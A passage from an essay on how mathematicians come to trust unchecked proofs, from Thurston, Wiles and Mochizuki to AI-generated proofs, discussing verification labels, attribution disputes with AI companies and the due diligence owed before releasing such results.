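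Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He cited Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colors are enough for any map. He thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and could not learn this from the computation. Doubts about the theorem, in his view, had little to do with the controversy.

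He also described learning, as a graduate student, which results to trust. He found published theorems that specialists knew to be false, and accepted facts that had no written source. When he asked about them, people could explain the argument or send him to someone who could. He concluded that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of a community and that documents are secondary. He thought people are not very good at checking a proof's formal correctness but quite good at sensing where its ideas are weak. He said he was not asking for a lower standard of proof.

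Mathematicians accepted Thurston's theorem in much this way. Most topologists knew little of the geometry it needed, so he wrote notes and mailed them to about 1,200 people, gave many talks, and went through the details with those who were ready for them. At a workshop in 1980, he found that some parts of the proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while for other parts the reverse was true. His colleagues began to use the theorem, relying on partial documents, their experience of his work, and the opinions of experts who had spent a long time with him.

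Thurston's earlier work on foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, does not fit well with Jaffe and Quinn's theory of dead areas. He proved major theorems quickly and published complete proofs of the most important ones, but within a couple of years people were leaving the subject. He blamed this partly on papers that outsiders found too hard to learn from, and partly on the lack of theorems left for others to claim.

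Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, answered that Thurston was an extraordinarily powerful mathematician who could learn through conversation, whereas most people depend on the literature, and for them "the written documents really are primary". As an example, they cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which then had serious problems and which Thurston had used to support his own side.

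### Wiles and the gap of 1993–94

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Ken Ribet had shown that any solution would produce an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, that was not modular, meaning that it had no match among certain highly symmetric functions. Wiles set out to prove that every elliptic curve of the relevant kind is modular, which would rule out any solution.

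He worked on this in secret for about seven years. In January 1993 he told his Princeton colleague Nick Katz, and they disguised a private check as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The students soon stopped coming, leaving Katz as the only listener, according to *The Proof*, a documentary broadcast by PBS. Katz found no errors. On June 23, 1993, Wiles announced the theorem at the end of three lectures in Cambridge, and the New York Times reported it on its front page the next day.

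Wiles did not make his manuscript public. He sent about 200 pages to the journal Inventiones Mathematicae, whose editor divided them among six referees, according to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015). Katz, one of the referees, spent July and August checking his part line by line with a French colleague, Luc Illusie, and e-mailed Wiles a question almost every day. Wiles could answer all of them until late August, when two successive replies failed to satisfy Katz. By the end of September, Wiles knew one of his main constructions did not work.

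For the next two months Wiles told very few people. Rumors spread, and other mathematicians pressed him to release the draft so that they could try to repair it. He refused because, according to Nautilus, he did not want to share the glory. *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures*, by Rubin and Silverberg, records that in early December he announced that one calculation was "not yet complete". The report also identifies what did not depend on that calculation, including a proof of a new result, that infinitely many essentially different elliptic curves are modular.

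Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor tried to repair the construction for most of 1994. On September 19 Wiles saw that the reason it failed was what he needed to complete an approach he had abandoned three years earlier. He and Taylor gave the new manuscripts to a small group, some of whom had them for a few weeks, before releasing them on October 25. Rubin (1994), in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem*, told mathematicians there was reason for optimism but they should stay cautious a little longer. The Annals of Mathematics published both papers in May 1995, nearly two years after the lectures.

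Both sides of the 1994 debate could claim some support from this. Thurston had written that experts quickly came to believe the proof because of its high-level ideas, and most of those ideas survived. But neither the experts in Cambridge nor Katz in the private course noticed the gap. Katz found it only when he had a written text and could keep questioning Wiles.

### Perelman's three preprints

Thurston had conjectured that every closed three-dimensional space, not just the Haken manifolds, can be cut into pieces with standard geometries. This implies the Poincaré conjecture, that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is a sphere. Thurston doubted that anyone would prove the general statement by extending his own argument, and Grigori Perelman instead proved it using Ricci flow, a process that Richard Hamilton had introduced for evening out the curvature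 of a space over time. Hamilton's program had stalled because the curvature can become infinite at some points, and Perelman found a way to control what happens there.

Perelman posted three papers on arXiv in November 2002, March 2003 and July 2003. They totaled about 70 pages and left many steps to the reader. He held no press conference and submitted nothing to a journal. In the first paper's abstract, he claimed only a "sketch" of a proof of Thurston's conjecture, which was the kind of candor Jaffe and Quinn had asked for. In April 2003 he lectured in the United States and answered questions from specialists before going home.

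By the summer of 2006, three pairs of mathematicians had released long accounts that filled in the details of Perelman's proof. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott reported that his preprints contained some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but that his own methods could fix them all. John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book-length proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu at first described their paper as giving a complete proof, but revised the description after they were criticized for seeming to claim too much.

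Mathematicians gave Perelman the credit, although the checking had taken three and a half years and his papers never appeared in a journal. He declined a Fields Medal in 2006 and the million-dollar Clay prize in 2010, saying that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. The outcome supports Atiyah and Schwarz against Jaffe and Quinn's rule that a major share must go to whoever completes the rigorous work. It also weakens Jaffe and Quinn's prediction that researchers will avoid a subject when someone else already has the credit, since several teams were willing to spend years on another person's proof for a problem this famous.

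### Nelson's withdrawal

In late September 2011 Edward Nelson of Princeton announced on a mailing list for logicians that Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, was inconsistent. If he had been right, the axioms would have implied every statement about whole numbers, including 0 = 1. He put an outline and a longer draft online.

Nelson's argument used a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's about the length of the shortest program that prints a given number. Chaitin showed that every consistent theory has a limit, and that the theory cannot prove of any particular number that it needs a program longer than that limit. The limit has to be larger than the length of the theory's own description. Nelson applied the theorem to a long succession of theories while keeping a single limit for all of them. Terence Tao objected, in a discussion on a mathematics blog, that there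 are only finitely many descriptions shorter than a given limit and that Nelson's succession contained more theories than that. Eventually a theory's description would be too long for the limit, and Chaitin's theorem would no longer apply. Daniel Tausk, a mathematician in São Paulo, independently raised the same problem.

Nelson defended the argument at first, but on October 1, less than a week after the announcement, he wrote that Tao was right, thanked him and withdrew the claim. The episode took up a few days of other mathematicians' time and did little harm to his standing. The outline was short enough for an expert to test its main idea without reading the whole draft, and Nelson understood the objection.

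### Hales, Scholze and the limits of human referees

Thomas Hales did what Jaffe and Quinn asked of an author. In 1998 he supplied about 250 pages of text for his proof of the Kepler conjecture, along with its computer programs and data. The referees did not certify the proof because, as an editor of the Annals told him, they had run out of energy. Hales had no error to correct or specific objection to answer. He completed a formal proof in August 2014, sixteen years after announcing the theorem.

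In December 2020, Peter Scholze published a challenge to formalize a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, before anyone else had questioned it. He had doubts about the theorem, which underlies their new approach to analysis. Johan Commelin led a group that translated it into Lean, with Scholze answering their questions. They had checked the part he was most worried about within six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. Scholze said the work also taught him what made the proof succeed.

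### Mochizuki and an author whose answers did not persuade

In these cases mathematicians tolerated an unchecked proof when a known person took responsibility for it and answered questions until others could explain the argument themselves or show where it failed. Whether an AI-generated proof can meet that condition depends on who takes responsibility for it. Wiles met the condition only partly, since he answered his referees but kept the manuscript from everyone else, and his colleagues complained about this. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture fits the pattern worst.

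The conjecture concerns whole numbers a and b with no common factor and their sum c. The number d is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture is that c rarely exceeds d by much. More precisely, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have c larger than d raised to that exponent.

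In August 2012 Mochizuki, an established number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling more than 500 pages on his website. They relied on a theory he had developed largely alone. That November O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that a proof has to convince other mathematicians and that the person claiming it is responsible for convincing them. Mochizuki answered questions, though he did not go on a lecture tour as Perelman had. He worked through the papers with visitors to Kyoto, spoke to a workshop in Oxford by video link and wrote long replies to critics.

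In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing Mochizuki's proof with him. They concluded that the argument for Corollary 3.12, which is essential to the proof, had a gap that small changes could not repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating distinct objects as identical. Neither side persuaded the other. In 2021 a journal published by Mochizuki's institute printed the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Most number theorists who had followed the dispute did not change their minds, because the referees' approval gave them no answer to Scholze and Stix that they could understand and repeat.

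Joshi (2025) has since taken a third position. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, he argues that Mochizuki's papers lack a way to produce the many distinct structures that the theory needs, and offers his own theory to supply them. In November 2025 he published an FAQ about a claimed proof that combines his papers with Mochizuki's work. Specialists must now assess a second long, unfamiliar theory before they can settle the status of the first.

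Thurston's account helps explain the deadlock. His proof was also foreign to most of its first readers, but he spent years teaching them to think as he did, until many could use and extend the ideas without him. Mochizuki has convinced a small group, mostly around Kyoto, but people outside it still report that they cannot follow the disputed step. An author's willingness to answer questions is therefore not enough unless independent experts can turn the answers into an argument of their own.

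Mochizuki has now turned to Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), an April progress report on joint work with Yuichiro Hoshi, Go Yamashita and others, presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification. The report contained only skeletal code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12. The abc conjecture is short and easy to state, so a finished formal proof would leave little room to dispute whether the conjecture is true, even among mathematicians who had given up on the papers.

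## Whether AI proofs may be posted like any other preprint

A company that releases an unchecked AI-generated proof can defend itself by pointing to the custom of posting preprints. The defense has three premises:

1. Mathematicians post their work before anyone else has checked it.
2. This is acceptable because readers know that posting a proof certifies nothing, and because authors and readers correct the mistakes.
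3. An AI-generated proof puts readers in the same position if the company posts it with its verification status, a label stating who or what has checked it and how far.

If all three are true, a company may post AI-generated proofs just as mathematicians post preprints. This conclusion covers only posting, so it would not justify announcing a result to the press or give journals a reason to accept a proof.

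### Whether the author has read the proof

Mathematicians do post work that only they have checked. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of nine mathematicians, describes the norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. So at least one person has followed the argument in an ordinary preprint, which may not be true of an AI-generated proof.

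According to *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), websites that collect open problems, such as the database of Erdős's problems, already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many are likely to be correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof. Vouching for a proof means giving a personal assurance that one understands it, has checked it and will answer for it. Several of the people who submitted these proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

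Human authors do not check everything either. They divide long papers among themselves and cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. But a co-author or whoever proved the cited theorem has normally worked through each part, so readers have someone to ask about it.

People also read many AI-generated proofs carefully before they go online. The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a model prove a supporting lemma but not a main theorem. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find errors in it, and then reads it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but does not treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct.

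In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) checked longer arguments. They used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to prove five results about Banach spaces (a type of space, often with infinitely many dimensions, in which every vector has a length). Four of the proofs were essentially correct, but they contained small errors and imprecise citations, and the model sometimes called a step "immediate" when it still needed an argument. The fifth had the right overall plan, but the model only outlined some parts and used terms before defining them. Acuaviva and Acuaviva reorganized it and supplied what was missing, and the finished version is about 50 pages long.

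The model had also found a second proof of one of the theorems. The authors had not checked it as thoroughly as the first, so they left it out of the paper and put it on the project's website as part of the record. They vouch only for the printed proof, which the custom of posting preprints clearly covers. Whether the custom also covers the second proof depends on why readers tolerate unchecked work.

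### Who corrects the mistakes

Readers tolerate errors in preprints partly because authors have a reason to be careful. If a paper is wrong, colleagues will be slower to believe the author's next one. Authors also answer questions and correct mistakes, as Wiles and Nelson did, because they understand their arguments well enough to recognize a valid objection.

If nobody at a company understands a proof, the company cannot answer questions about it directly. It can pass them on to the model, which may well give a correct explanation. But the reader then has to check that explanation too, without knowing whether the model would recognize a fatal objection.

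A company has more money than any professor and more to lose, but its reputation depends on many things besides mathematics, and few of its customers will hear about an error in a proof. Mathematicians also have little influence over it. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the number theorist Calegari (2026) credits OpenAI's October papers with "some tremendous ideas" but says that they are atrociously written and poorly attributed, and that some are wrong. He still advises mathematicians to focus on how they hire, publish and train students, because they have far more control over those things than over "trillion-dollar companies".

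A company's claim to take responsibility for its papers is more convincing if the company names a mathematician who will answer for each one, or commits to investigating objections and correcting errors. Otherwise, other mathematicians have to fix mistakes that the author should fix.

### The same text under three names

The same 40-page proof could appear on arXiv under the name of a respected specialist, an unknown amateur or an AI company. Its correctness would be the same, but readers would have different grounds for believing it.

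Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the specialist's claims of this kind are correct, against 1% of claims by unknown amateurs. A reader studies the first ten pages, where an error would show up in half of all wrong proofs, and finds none. If p is the share of correct claims, the chance that the proof is right is now p / (p + (1 − p)/2), or about 97% for the specialist and 2% for the amateur. It is therefore reasonable to go on reading the specialist's paper and put the amateur's aside, even though the two texts are identical. Mathematicians who do this will sometimes overlook a correct proof by an amateur.

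If 80% of a company's comparable releases had proved correct, the same calculation would give 89%. But outsiders can seldom estimate that success rate. Tao complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made and how much people helped. A company that wants readers to trust its unread proofs because its earlier ones were correct has to publish a record that readers can examine.

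Who signs a proof also matters to a reader who gets stuck on a step. The specialist can explain the step, and an amateur who wrote the proof can at least try, but the company may have nobody who can do either.

With a formal proof, the reader no longer needs p once people have confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one. A company with no standing among mathematicians can then give better evidence for a theorem than a famous specialist's name on the paper would. But the formal check may not cover the written argument, as with the Navier–Stokes proof, and the reader stuck on page 12 still has nobody to ask.

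### Status labels and publicity

A repository can use a label to tell readers that no human author has checked an AI-generated proof. Hexagon, a repository for research-level mathematics and theoretical computer science, displays one label for who or what wrote the text and another for how much of the work people understand. Anthropic released *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there in October 2026. The paper's labels are "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". According to the page, the result has a Lean proof, an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers worked with the model on the presentation. A specialist can learn more from this page about how the paper was produced than from most preprints.

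Labels are only as reliable as the people who apply them. Hexagon screens submissions but does not referee them, and it states that accepting a work is not a judgment of its correctness. In November its newest works included a four-page paper, labeled "Human understanding: all parts", that claimed to prove that a continuous interval "is precisely discretized to an infinite set of boundary points". The contributor may honestly believe the label, but it is hardly evidence that the argument makes sense. Readers can confirm a label that names a specific check, such as a Lean file that anyone can run.

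Experts can work with an uncertain result as long as they keep track of the uncertainty. The Computational Complexity post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) begins with a note that it will assume the recent proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic are correct. Readers could then discuss the results' consequences without mistaking the assumption for an endorsement.

A company's announcement may reach millions of people who never open the paper and could not interpret its label if they did. Human mathematicians get premature headlines too, as Wiles did, but a company has a publicity department and a product to sell. The premise that a label puts readers in the same position is therefore reasonable for mathematicians who open the paper but false for most people who hear about it. This is a good reason for a company to leave an unverified result out of its publicity, or to state the verification status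 in the first sentence of any announcement. It is a weaker reason to keep the paper off a repository, where most readers are specialists.

A separate venue could make a proof's verification status harder to miss. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a site for AI-generated mathematics where mathematicians would examine, correct and attribute results and eventually validate them. Acuaviva and Acuaviva would accept public platforms for AI-generated attempts if unverified material is "unmistakably labelled as unverified" and the platform records every correction. A separate site would protect readers who want only vouched-for papers, but specialists might never look at it, so a correct proof could go unread for a long time.

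### What a release is for

The argument from preprints assumes that people release a proof to show that a theorem is true and let others check it. Many mathematicians consider this only a small part of the reason to release one. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal, conceptual understanding. Traditionally, mathematicians give talks about a major solution, discuss it and simplify it until it can go into a textbook for students. The medalists objected that companies often announce solutions in a rush, which leaves no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They feared that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground".

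All of these objections apply to correct proofs too. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared a week after AI had settled one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and the solution came with a formal proof. Accurately stating whether a proof has been verified would not have satisfied the signatories, because a company can fully disclose how it checked a proof and still leave everyone else to find the ideas in it and trace their origins.

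Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at Cambridge, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want understanding and use problems to reach it. He thought having both had been good for mathematics, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of others, but had never paid him. If a solution has value in itself, a company that posts a correct one has contributed something even before anyone explains it, though Gowers was not defending the release of unchecked proofs.

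More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the two responses, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding but thought the signatories had overlooked their own profession's part in the problem. Universities count papers and journals compete for results, so he found it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what those institutions reward. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, pointed out that the medalists had themselves skipped consultation because they were in a hurry. He also disputed their statement that mathematicians nurture students and ideas with great care, citing among other examples Karen Uhlenbeck, later the first woman to win the Abel Prize,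 who heard early in her career that "people did not hire women".

These criticisms show that mathematicians have often failed to pursue understanding, but it can still be the right goal. They do weaken any claim that companies are disrupting a system that had been working well. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as universities have given it for a new proof. Mathematicians could do this without the companies' cooperation, and it would give somebody a career reason to explain the proofs that companies leave unexplained.

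### A machine-checked proof that nobody understands

The dispute over purpose is sharpest once correctness is settled. Suppose a company posts a formal proof of a famous conjecture, independent experts confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, and nobody can explain why the theorem is true.

Tao would regard such a proof as incomplete. His rule of thumb is that a result should not appear in print unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give experts a clear, correct and properly attributed talk on it. He describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. A formal check completes only the verification. He also warns that a polished text can be hard to learn from. Human authors tend to write with visible effort where they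 found the argument difficult, so readers know where to slow down. In an AI-generated text, the routine and difficult steps may look equally easy.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He argued that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. His main example was the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof spans thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen concluded that building on machine-checked proofs expands the mathematical toolkit. He called understanding "in some sense, a luxury", because a truth can be useful before anyone can explain it.

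The classification supports part of this, since it shows that mathematicians can accept a theorem without any one person grasping the whole proof. But each part had an author who understood it and could teach it to someone else. An AI-generated proof might have no part that anyone understands, in which case gathering the right experts would not be enough to explain it. Nguyen expects that "a village of mathematicians" may still have to interpret such proofs.

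Tao's rule is more persuasive for journals than for repositories. Readers take a journal article to mean that a result is ready to use and learn from, which isn't true of a proof that nobody can explain. Withholding such a proof from a repository would only delay the explanation, while other mathematicians spent time on a question that the company had already answered. The panel that described the norm for human authors also wants significant AI results to come out as soon as possible, and wants the company to help pay for the work of understanding them. Posting a formally verified proof with the label "not yet understood" fits Tao's stages well, as long as nobody treats posting as the final stage.

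### Whether AI-generated proofs should meet a higher standard

In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) proposes that people who report AI-generated results should do more than other authors: write an explanation of the result themselves, provide a formal proof, and publish the exact prompts, the model's version and any software that guided the model. He wants formal proofs for much the same reason as Riehl, and human-written explanations because models write at length about routine steps and only briefly about new ones. He wants the prompts published because he fears that prompting could become a secret art, as solving cubic equations was in the sixteenth century.

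He praises OpenAI's July 2026 release of a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem in graph theory, because it included the full two-page prompt and a Lean proof. The prompt told independent agents to try different approaches and others to look for errors in their work, a method mathematicians could copy. But OpenAI did not say which version of the model it used.

Boldt expects authors who use AI to object that it is unfair to hold them to requirements other mathematicians do not face. He answers that they do substantially less work and should therefore carry a higher "burden of proof". He adds that the requirements would protect referees from a flood of quickly produced, low-quality papers and would increase human understanding. The argument about work is the weakest of the three, since nobody asks a mathematician who found a proof in an afternoon to check it more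 carefully than one who needed ten years. Protecting referees is a better reason, because authors who use AI can produce papers much faster than anyone can read them.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva want mathematicians to judge a proof by the usual standards of correctness, novelty, significance and clarity, however its authors found it. They worry that if a theorem loses value whenever AI helped to prove it, authors will hide the help, which is hard to detect. Young researchers would be under the most pressure, because one or two results can decide whether they get a job. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, agrees that there should be one standard of correctness but would assign credit differently. He would credit the author only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation, even if a person did the rest by hand.

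Acuaviva and Acuaviva are closer to Boldt on the duties of authors than this suggests. They think AI assistance increases an author's responsibility. They ask authors to separate new ingredients from standard ones, give precise references and indicate where people verified the argument. They would reserve authorship for people who can explain, defend and correct the result. They reject valuing a finished theorem less because AI helped prove it, which is compatible with asking for extra care before its release.

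Their concern about concealment, which Chow also raised against Riehl's norm, is a good reason not to impose Boldt's full list on individual mathematicians. It hardly applies to AI companies, which want the public to know what their models did. Companies could also meet a higher standard more easily than individuals, since they already have the prompts and can formalize proofs quickly.

### Two experts who signed a model's proof

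A company can avoid much of the dispute by finding mathematicians who are willing to understand a proof and put their names to it. Anthropic did this in the autumn of 2026 with a result on two basic problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps for n points. Many computer scientists believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used that belief as evidence that other problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

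Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into one about multiplying two tables of numbers. One table has N rows and D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. Their product has N² entries, but only about N²/√D of them are needed. Computing just those takes about D multiplications each, or N²√D in total, while computing the whole product takes at least N² steps.

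A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole product by breaking it into smaller and smaller multiplications, which form a branching tree. The new algorithm skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry. The wanted entries share many of the remaining branches, so the total work falls to about N²/D^0.063. If D is a million, this saves only a factor of about 2.4, before counting some enormous constants, and for that D the theorem requires N to be at least 10¹⁰⁸. But any saving that grows with the size of the problem is enough to refute the two conjectures.

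An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and the model found this algorithm instead, with no human input during the session. In September Anthropic showed it to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They were well placed to judge it because they had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. They simplified the presentation, used known connections between the problems in place of the model's, and extended the algorithm to answer questions about entries not known in advance. They left out slightly faster versions that were much more complicated. They state on the first page that Claude discovered the algorithm and that they take full responsibility for the paper.

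After the two authors had finished writing, Anthropic used a model to verify the main results in Lean. The list of verified theorems includes 3SUM and shortest paths for whole numbers, but not the versions for real numbers or the refutation of three related conjectures. Readers still depend on the authors for the results missing from the list. The offer of payment might make some readers more cautious, although the authors disclosed it and have reputations to protect. Other people could build on the paper quickly, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

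This approach depends on finding experts with enough time, and a company could hardly arrange it for hundreds of papers at once. Anthropic did not use it for the 3-SAT paper, which it posted three weeks later with itself as the only named contributor. Both main theorems have formal proofs, so there is no reason to doubt either. But a student puzzled by a step in the 3SUM paper can write to Alman or Vassilevska Williams. For the 3-SAT paper, the student has to write to Anthropic, which labels the paper as only partly understood by people.

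## What a laboratory should do before it releases a proof

A company that cannot find experts to sign every paper can still do a good deal before it releases one. Due diligence is the work that a laboratory owes its readers before a release, and it consists of six separate duties:

- Make sure that the proof is correct, or state how far anyone has checked it.
- Search the literature to find out whether the result is new.
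- Credit the people whose ideas the proof uses.
- Write the proof so that a specialist can learn from it.
- Disclose the method, including the model, the prompts, the cost and what people contributed.
- Disclose the failures, meaning how many comparable problems the model tried and did not solve.

A laboratory can fulfill the first duty and neglect all the others. A Lean file can establish that a theorem is true, but readers cannot learn from it whether someone proved the theorem decades ago or whose ideas the argument borrows. OpenAI got into trouble over novelty in October 2025 and over attribution in August 2026, and neither dispute was about whether the mathematics was correct.

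### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

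Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that Weil deleted his post, and that OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs and acknowledged the mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Terence Tao and other mathematicians took it as evidence that AI was useful for difficult literature searches, which is a fair description of what GPT-5 had done.

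The missing check would have taken little effort. The model had located existing papers, so anyone who opened them could have seen who solved the problems, and an email to Bloom would have clarified what his label meant. Seven months later, Bloom put his name to a paper verifying OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts.

### The charge of research misconduct

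On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results by an internal version of its model Astra. All ten came with Lean proofs that contained no gaps (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs*, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* calls the solutions to two of the Erdős problems in the batch, together with the unit distance disproof, a "watershed moment".

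OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Experts soon disputed this for two of the ten. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University went further and told Howlett that OpenAI was deliberately disregarding earlier work, which he thought pointed to research misconduct.

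Miller's complaint concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. A method associated with Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies limits the density by using a function f that is zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more. Its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, must never be negative. If the balls have diameter 1, their centers are at least 1 apart. The limit comes from adding up the values of f at the differences between all pairs of centers, including each center paired with itself. Pairs of different centers contribute zero or less, so the total is at most f(0) per ball. A standard identity rewrites the total in terms of f̂ and shows that the total per ball is at least f̂(0) times the number of balls per unit of volume. There can therefore be at most f(0)/f̂(0) balls per unit of volume, and a choice of f that makes this ratio smaller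 gives a tighter limit.

OpenAI's model worked out how tight this limit on density can become in high dimensions. At its tightest, the limit is multiplied by about 0.658 with each added dimension. An important step, explained in OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, uses the Mellin transform, which analyzes how a function behaves when distances are rescaled. This turns the Fourier transform into a reflection combined with a known factor, which is much easier to handle.

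In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, Miller objected that OpenAI presented this use of the Mellin transform as its first new idea, although he and Cohn had used it prominently in *Some Properties of Optimal Functions for Sphere Packing* (2016), which OpenAI did not cite. That paper was about dimensions 8 and 24, so OpenAI's theorem about high dimensions was new, although one of its main tools had already been published.

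The other dispute concerned groups, the structures that mathematicians use to study symmetry. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate every finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. For more than 25 years nobody knew of a group that was not sofic, and OpenAI's model constructed one. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Gábor Kun works, explained how much the proof owes to earlier research. Kun had shown that the finite networks approximating certain groups split, after a negligible change, into well-connected pieces. Kun and Andreas Thom had then shown that if an approximation consists of a single such piece, other related groups must also have good finite approximations. The model found a way to extract one suitable piece from Kun's many, so that Kun and Thom's theorem applied, and chose a related group that lacks such approximations.

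Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge argued that the two earlier papers, from 2016 and 2019, showed mathematicians had not been at a stalemate. OpenAI's manuscript lists both results as its main inputs, and he accepted that the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas. He blamed the "big PR machine" for the announcement. The complaint about the sphere-packing paper was more serious because the paper itself lacked the citation.

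An OpenAI spokesperson told Howlett that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The company planned small updates to the paper that week and reworded the claim about a decade without progress. The Lean proofs had already dealt with correctness, and the company's answer did not address the main complaint, which was Miller's objection to the lack of credit.

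Miller has good evidence of a missing citation but much weaker evidence that OpenAI left it out deliberately. He inferred that the 2016 paper was in the training data. Even if it was, models often reproduce ideas without their sources, and the people who edited the manuscript may not have known where this one came from. A company that knows its models omit sources has more reason to search for them itself.

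Thom later raised a problem that no literature search could solve. He and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to work on matching Kun's pieces. After the August release, he asked OpenAI researchers whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Mark Sellke, replied in a single line that this had not happened. In September, when discussing its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out that de-identified data from people's use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom now considers the earlier answer unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. He doesn't claim to have proof that OpenAI used his chats, but he wants the company to disclose the basis for its denial.

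Outsiders cannot check such a denial, because only the company has the records. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) therefore calls for unpublished research to be protected by default, in addition to the usual rules about citing published work.

### A correct proof that an expert could not learn from

Another of the ten results concerned games for two cooperating players who cannot talk to each other but may share quantum particles. If they cannot win a game every time, their chance of winning every copy shrinks as they play more copies at once. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it shrinks at least at a polynomial rate. OpenAI's model built on his paper and proved that it shrinks exponentially.

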